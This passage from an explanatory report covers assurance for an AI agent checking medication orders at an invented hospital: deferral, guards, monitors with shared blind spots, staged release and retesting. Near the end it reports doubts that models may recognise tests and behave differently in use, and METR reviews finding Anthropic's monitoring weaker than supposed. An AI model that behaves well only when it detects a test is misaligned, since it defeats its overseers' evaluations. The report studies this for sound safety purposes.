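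The experiment used an online survey, and the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the change. On the other hand, the researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, whereas a system in use would let some through. *MPD²-Router* (2026) cites better results from CoDoC, a 2023 medical screening system in which selective deferral improved accuracy and reduced workload. Before relying on such figures, a hospital should check whether the doctors knew that the AI had deferred.

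Partial deferral poses a similar risk at the invented hospital. If the agent reports that an order has no harmful interactions but defers on the dose, the pharmacist may check the dose less carefully than needed. The hospital can have the agent send the pharmacist the whole order without comment, or require the pharmacist to record a separate decision about the dose.

Pharmacists' mistakes also affect how often the agent should defer. In the earlier cost comparison for 1,000 hard orders, which assumed that pharmacists make no mistakes, deferring all 1,000 was the best policy if every agent error was a wrong approval. Suppose instead that pharmacists wrongly approve 1% of the orders they receive. Deferring everything then costs the equivalent of 11,000 checks, while letting the agent decide only the 500 orders it marks 99% costs 10,500.

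An agent that defers could still suggest a decision and cite a source for it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 doctors in dermatology an AI's answers with citations. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones. When a doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor rejected the AI's answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support it, but in only 8 of 23 if one did.

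These numbers are small, and the doctors judged for themselves whether a citation supported the answer, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. The gap is still large enough that the hospital should test for it by including orders where the agent makes a wrong suggestion and links to a genuine dosing table that seems to support it.

Frequent warnings can also lead people to override important ones out of habit. *PRISMA* (2026) cites reviews in which clinicians overrode 63% to 95% of alerts from medical software, although overriding an alert is often correct. By the earlier estimate for ordinary orders, the agent would defer about 178 orders needlessly each day and catch 1.4 errors. A pharmacist who checked 60 deferred orders a day would see one of those errors about every two days, and might stop looking closely.

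A heavy workload can also make people less accurate. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when 50 is typical. The paper proposes a method that accounts for a person's accumulated workload before sending them another case. In the invented surge, tired pharmacists might make more mistakes on the 400 orders they do reach, which would add to the harm from the 800 unhandled orders.

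### Rehearsing the handover

The pharmacists who will handle deferred orders should take the test, using the same software they will use on the job. The hospital can add orders with known errors to a copy of their normal queue, so that no decision reaches a patient. It should time each order from the deferral to the pharmacist's decision and report the slowest 5% as well as the average, because the average can be 20 minutes even when one order in 20 waits five hours.

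The hospital can test how the agent's message affects decisions by assigning the same faulty orders at random to three groups of pharmacists. One group sees the order with no mention of the agent, another sees "the agent defers", and the third sees a specific reason, such as "the unit of weight is unclear". *AI, Take the Wheel* cites evidence that people rely on AI more sensibly when they learn where and why it might fail. Each group needs about 300 decisions on faulty orders to give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed errors from 31% to 42%, as in the clinicians' experiment. It needs more if a few pharmacists make most of the decisions, because one person's decisions tend to be alike.

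The share of faulty orders also matters, because pharmacists will quickly learn to look for errors if half the orders in a test contain them. At a more realistic share, such as 1 in 50, a test with 300 faulty orders would need 15,000 orders in total, which would take 750 hours to check. The hospital could instead hide a few faulty orders in the pharmacists' real work over several months, with a second pharmacist ready to stop any they approve.

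The hospital should rehearse the surge separately. It can raise the deferral rate in the copied system to 60% without telling the pharmacists on duty, then count how many urgent orders they reach in time. It should also record how long they take to notice the common cause and whom they call. It can then repeat the exercise at night or with the phones switched off.

SFMTA wants regulators to require similar tabletop and on-road exercises of driverless-car companies, with requirements that increase with fleet size. The hospital should also repeat its rehearsal before it gives the agent more work. If the agent takes on 4,000 orders a day and still defers 15%, pharmacists will receive 600, which is 200 more than they can handle on a normal day.

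## Assembling the evidence and deciding how far to trust the system

The invented hospital has measured the agent's error rate on ordinary orders, tested it on novelty classes, measured its confidence and run rehearsals with pharmacists. Its managers still have to decide which orders, if any, the agent may approve alone. An assurance case combines these results into a written argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

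Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates of such arguments for Britain's defence laboratory, build them from claims about the system, facts that serve as evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence justifies the claims. A claim with no justification is an assumption. A claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague for evidence to support directly, so the writer divides it into smaller claims until tests can settle each one.

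Suppose pharmacists marked 3,000 of the agent's decisions and found no errors. That is evidence for the claim that the agent errs less than once in 1,000 orders. The argument linking the evidence to the claim is that the orders were a random sample of ordinary work, that the marking was correct and that the hospital will use the same version of the agent. If the marking was poor, the result no longer supports the claim, even though the pharmacists found no errors.

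A defeater is a reason why a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim false, such as ten wrong approvals in a later sample of 3,000. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim that may still be true, such as the discovery that the markers read the same faulty weight field as the agent. Part of the hospital's case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater | Answer |
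|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own decisions are wrong less than once in 1,000 orders | 3,000 random orders without an error | The markers relied on the same records as the agent | A second pharmacist re-marks a sample after weighing the patients |
| The patient is protected when the agent meets an unfamiliar order it would get wrong | Trials of hidden novelty classes | The agent missed nearly all its errors on changed units | A separate program compares each weight with the patient's last one |
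| Pharmacists decide deferred orders correctly and in time | Rehearsals of the handover | One fault could cause 1,200 deferrals in a day | An alarm for surges, and extra pharmacists on call |
| The agent in use is the one the hospital tested | Version records | The supplier changes the model without notice | A contract that forbids this, and a daily check |

The hospital should be less confident in the whole case than in each claim that supports it. If it is 95% confident in each of these four claims, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%. To be 95% confident in all four, it would need to be nearly 99% confident in each. Bloomfield and colleagues describe calculating the combined effect of such doubts as a research topic, and say that in many situations assessors can only judge whether each doubt still matters.

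In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say that no credible new information should be able to change the verdict on a critical system. They want an argument with no gaps, in which any remaining doubt is stated with reasons why the risk is negligible. Koopman objects that nobody can write a gapless argument about an open world. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the writer can still list what is poorly understood, and then monitor it or accept the risk openly. For example, the hospital can't list every future change to its records, so it can write down that its novelty classes may be incomplete and say who will watch for new ones.

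A team that wants the agent to succeed may overlook defeaters. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest developing a counter-case to refute the claim. The hospital could give this job to a pharmacist who had no part in choosing the agent.

### Ranking the evidence

This table ranks evidence that the agent can be trusted with unfamiliar orders, from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | What it leaves open |
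|---|---|
| The agent says it knows its limits | Whether its decisions match what it says |
| The supplier reports a high score on a public test of adaptation | Whether the score carries over to medication orders, the hospital's harness and cases where the agent should stop |
| The agent's confidence matches its success rate on ordinary orders | Whether it can pick out its own errors, and whether the match survives a change |
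| The agent makes few errors on a random sample of past orders | Rare kinds of order, and changes since those orders |
| It has low selective risk, without excessive deferrals, in novelty classes the supplier has seen | Whether the supplier tuned the agent to those classes |
| It does equally well in secret novelty classes written by outsiders | Surprises the outsiders did not imagine, and how pharmacists respond to deferrals |
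| Limited service confirms the results from the secret classes | Rare events, wider use and the next version of the agent |

How the evidence ranks depends on the claim. For the error rate on ordinary work, the random sample is better evidence than any number of novelty classes, because the test does not present those classes at the rate they occur on the wards. Weak evidence can also be decisive when it is unfavourable. If an agent fails the supplier's own examples, the hospital can end the evaluation, even though passing them would have shown little.

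Bloomfield and Rushby warn against evidence that describes only the assessors' effort. "We tested 59 novelty classes" describes what the hospital did, so the case needs a claim about the agent, such as that it can pass at least 95% of the listed classes.

### How much weight self-assessment can bear

Bloomfield and Rushby would trust the AI component as little as possible. They argue that testing alone can't show that a critical system fails rarely enough, so engineers normally also rely on a near-complete understanding of its design. Because nobody understands a neural network that well, they want conventional programs, which they call guards, to check the AI's behaviour as it runs and intervene when necessary.

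Their clearest example is a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a block of airspace. Ordinary navigation equipment can detect when the drone is about to leave, and ordinary guidance software can turn it back, so the safety claim holds no matter how badly the AI flies.

Defence in depth means combining guards in layers. In a nuclear power station, one system runs the plant, another keeps it within safe limits and a third shuts it down if it exceeds those limits. Only the shutdown system has to meet the station's safety target. The other two make shutdowns rare, which matters because shutdowns are disruptive and expensive.

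Advocates of competence-aware systems want the component itself to provide some of the evidence for trusting it. Israelsen and colleagues call for software that estimates its safety margin for each task. Rueß and Burton suggest that an emergency braking system could attach a confidence level to the position and movement of every object around the car, and use these to choose its action.

Their argument is strong when a conventional guard has nothing reliable to check. A car's guard can't protect a pedestrian it can't detect, and detecting pedestrians generally requires machine learning. A guard for the hospital agent would need a language model to understand doctors' notes. Simple guards can also be crude. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a car whose main system recognises a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, while its emergency backup detects an unknown obstruction and brakes hard.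 They accept that many systems need both approaches, and disagree mainly about how much credit to give the AI's own reliability.

A guard also enforces only the rules someone thought to write, while an agent might doubt an order for a reason nobody had listed. In Yax and colleagues' experiment, however, self-assessment did not work reliably on unfamiliar cases. If it did, this advantage would be the best argument for it.

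Much of the dispute can be settled by considering the stakes. Bloomfield and Rushby use "strong" assurance for about one failure in a billion, "modest" for one in a million and "weak" for one in a thousand. No feasible test of self-assessment could support a claim of strong assurance. For less critical uses, they accept that properly randomised testing might be enough if its assumptions hold. The hospital's claim of fewer than 1 error in 1,000 is at the weak end of their scale, so measured self-assessment can provide more of the evidence for it than it could for an aircraft.

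The two approaches combine well if self-assessment can only add caution. When the agent is unsure, it may stop an order that the guard would let through, but it must never release an order that the guard has held, however confident it is. The guard then still protects the patient if the self-assessment fails.

The hospital can then use the results for each class to decide how much to rely on the agent's self-assessment there. Based on the invented trials of hidden classes, the case can rely partly on the agent's doubts about new drugs, but it should assume that the agent won't notice changed units.

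This arrangement fails if the agent controls when the guard runs. To save computing time, a programmer might run the weight check only on orders that the agent marks as doubtful. The check would then miss the confident errors it was meant to catch.

### Monitors with the same blind spot

A monitor adds little if it fails on the same orders as the agent. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise several proposed safety systems for cars because they check the car's planned movements against the same picture of the road that the main system uses. If a pedestrian is missing from that picture, neither system will react.

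Suppose the hospital agent wrongly approves two overdoses a day, and a dose-checking program missed only 1 overdose in 100 in its own test. If the program's misses were unrelated to the agent's errors, one overdose would get past both every 50 days on average. But if half of the agent's overdoses come from weights entered in pounds, and the program reads the same weight field, it will miss all of those, and about one overdose a day will reach a patient.

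The program can catch most of these overdoses if it also compares each weight with one from an earlier visit. Suppose a tenth of patients have no earlier weight, and the program misses 1 in 100 overdoses among the rest. One overdose would then get through about every eight days. Sending the patients without an earlier weight to a pharmacist would remove most of the remaining risk.

The hospital should therefore test a monitor on the agent's own mistakes. It can collect the wrong decisions the agent would have acted on and count how many the monitor stops. A second language model used as the monitor might judge 99% of all orders correctly and still stop none of these mistakes. Choosing a monitor from a different supplier, or one trained on different data, may help, but Bloomfield and Rushby say that testers can establish only modest confidence that two systems fail independently.

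Bloomfield and colleagues include three kinds of guard in their template for a monitor, covering the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. At the hospital, one guard could check that a ward has confirmed its units, another that the dosing database is responding, and a third that the dose is below a fixed limit. The guards use different information, so one fault is less likely to disable all three.

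Sources of information can also conflict. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and never correctly predicted her path. The hospital needs a rule for such conflicts, such as having the program hold an order when two weights differ greatly.

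### Releasing the agent in stages

Tests before release leave doubts that only real use can reduce, so the hospital should give the agent authority gradually:

| Stage | What the agent may do | What the hospital needs before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Decide live orders without anyone seeing or using the decisions | An error rate within the claim, and passes in the hidden novelty classes |
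| Confirmed decisions | Make decisions on two wards that take effect only after a pharmacist confirms them | Evidence that pharmacists catch planted errors and handle deferrals in time |
| Limited authority | Decide orders for low-risk drugs on those wards alone | A random audit within the claim, and no unexplained serious error |
| Wider authority | Take on more wards or drugs, one step at a time | The same evidence for each addition |

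During four weeks of silent running, the agent would decide 56,000 orders. If it disagreed with the pharmacists on 1% of them, a second pharmacist could settle all 560 disagreements in 28 hours. The second pharmacist would also have to check a random sample of the other orders, because the agent and the first pharmacist can make the same mistake.

Silent running does not show how pharmacists will behave once they see the agent's decisions. It may also end before any important change to records or equipment occurs. If such changes happen at random, six times a year on average, there is a 63% chance that four weeks will include none. So the hospital still has to introduce changes deliberately in a copy of the system.

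Deploying a system in small stages also lets limited evidence justify more use. Bloomfield and Rushby describe bootstrapping, in which the makers of an aircraft first justify one year of flying by a few planes, then use that year's record to help justify the next. If the makers already have good reason to be 95% confident that the design has no faults, a period without failures supports about ten times as many further hours. Testing for 10,000 hours without a failure would therefore justify about 100,000 hours of flight.

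An AI agent rarely comes with such good reasons. Without them, the chance of another n orders without an error after n correct ones is only about even. If the agent has decided 10,000 orders correctly, the next 10,000 would take five days across the whole hospital but 50 days on two wards that together place 200 orders a day. The smaller trial gives the hospital more time to find a problem before it affects many patients. Koopman criticises bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience. The first patients do bear more of the risk, which is a good reason to have pharmacists confirm the early decisions.

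### Deciding when to withdraw authority

Before the trial begins, the hospital should write down what would make it withdraw the agent, because people may explain away bad results once they have them. Suppose pharmacists audit 100 of the agent's decisions a day, or 3,000 in 30 days, and suspend it if they find seven or more errors. An agent that errs once in 2,000 decisions would reach that limit in about one 30-day period in a thousand, while one that errs once in 250 would reach it in about 95% of them.

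But at 1,700 decisions a day, the worse agent would make about 200 errors in the 30 days it takes to complete the audit. The hospital therefore needs other triggers. For example, a single approval of more than twice the maximum dose should immediately suspend the agent for that kind of order.

It also needs warnings that come before any harm. Engineers use safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold that shows when a claim in the assurance case may no longer hold. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a car should stay at least a metre away from pedestrians. Frequent breaches by one car suggest that its sensors are dirty or faulty, while breaches across the whole fleet suggest that the design or the assurance case is wrong. The hospital could count how often a patient's recorded weight more than doubles between visits. A rise on one ward would suggest that the ward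 had changed units, and a rise everywhere would suggest a problem with the record system.

Withdrawing the agent can cause harm. If the hospital switches it off completely, pharmacists will have to check 2,000 orders a day, which takes 100 hours, but they have time to check only 400. The hospital should keep enough trained staff on call to cover the shortfall, and practise withdrawing the agent from one ward or one kind of order at a time.

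Every incident should be recorded, including errors that a nurse caught before the patient received the dose. Aviation investigators examine incidents as well as crashes, and regulators can order repairs or ground a fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults made a fleet much safer in the long run, even if the fleet kept operating and some repairs were imperfect.

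The record should lead to new novelty classes as well as a repeat of the case that went wrong. Staff also have to feel able to report mistakes without being punished, or the record will contain mainly errors too obvious to hide.

### Retesting after every change

A change to the model or its harness can make part of the case outdated. Rueß and Burton list software updates after release among the things that make complex systems hard to predict. Bloomfield and colleagues' template for changes requires evidence that the agreed change is adequate, that engineers have implemented and deployed it correctly, and that the tools and procedures for making changes are adequate.

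The assurance case helps the hospital decide what to retest, because it links each result to the claims that depend on it:

| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| New version of the model | Ordinary orders, hidden novelty classes, self-assessment and a new period of silent running |
| New memory or summary settings | Long conversations in which a decision depends on something the agent learned earlier |
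| New tool or data source | Orders that use it, including some where it is missing or wrong |
| New wording when the agent defers | Pharmacists' decisions on deferred orders |
| New drug or dosing rule | Orders for that drug, plus ordinary orders that should be unaffected |

A small change can have wide effects, so each retest should also include a sample of ordinary orders. If the agent gets a new tool and its error rate rises on orders that don't need the tool, the hospital should repeat the full set of tests.

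The hospital also has to know when a change has happened. Each morning it could give the agent the same 50 orders, chosen because the tested version always decided them the same way. If an unannounced update changed the decision on 5% of such orders, the hospital would see at least one difference 92% of the time. The check could easily miss an update that affected only one rare drug, so the hospital still needs a contract that requires notice of updates and lets the hospital keep the old version until testing is complete.

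### What laws and standards ask for

Laws and standards increasingly call for this kind of argument, though few set a pass mark. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their lifecycle, and suppliers must state the accuracy in the instructions. People who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override it and stop it. Organisations that use such a system must monitor it and suspend its use if it presents a serious risk.

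An agent that checks prescriptions would probably count as high-risk because it is a medical device. The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products such as medical devices. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

The Act also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. But if a system keeps learning in use, changes that the supplier specified in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. The hospital's supplier could specify, for example, that the agent may learn a ward's units from an approved notice, but it would still have to show that the agent does this safely.

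The UN's rules on automated driving are more specific about limits. Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane, requires the system to detect when it is nearing the limits of the conditions it is permitted to operate in and ask the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car must begin a manoeuvre to reduce the risk, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. A broader UN regulation, which an expert group approved in January 2026, calls for manufacturers to provide a safety case, an audited safety management system and reports on cars in service.

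ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers harm that occurs when a system is inadequate for the situation even though it has not broken down. It classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as safe or unsafe. Developers are supposed to make the known unsafe scenarios safe and search for unknown unsafe ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby say the experiments behind such arguments are often massive but still incomplete. The hospital's comparable search uses novelty classes, silent running and incident records.

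UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, requires a safety case and has extensive requirements for safety performance indicators. It does not set a number of test miles or an acceptable crash rate. Developers of new technology can therefore choose suitable evidence, but the outcome depends heavily on the people who judge the safety case. The hospital can borrow the methods of both standards, but following them would not make its agent a lawful medical device.

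### An outside judgement

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes such an argument about the much larger risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Its numbered claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

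The report also lists doubts, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. This particular doubt is an undercutting defeater. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently in use, so the doubt weakens the evidence from every such test.

In October 2026, three researchers at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think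 Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than readers would suppose.

The conclusion of an assurance case can therefore be right even if its argument is poor. This matters when circumstances change, because an argument that relies on a model's limited capabilities becomes weaker with each more capable model. The hospital could make the same mistake after its trial on two wards. If no patient came to harm because pharmacists confirmed every decision, the trial supports keeping the confirmation but does not show that the agent can work without it.

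Outside reviewers can judge only what they are allowed to see. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, though it removed nothing.

METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This time readers could not check much of the reasoning. In the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

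The hospital should let its outside reviewers choose some of the tests, see individual failures as well as average scores, and publish their verdict without the supplier's permission. It can also test whether the reviewers would detect a bad agent by giving them several copies, some secretly weakened. For example, one copy might no longer defer orders that omit the patient's weight. If the reviewers pass a weakened copy, their approval of the real agent is weak evidence. If they catch all five of five weaknesses chosen at random from the hospital's list, the hospital can be 95% confident only that they would catch at least 55% of the kinds of weakness on that list.
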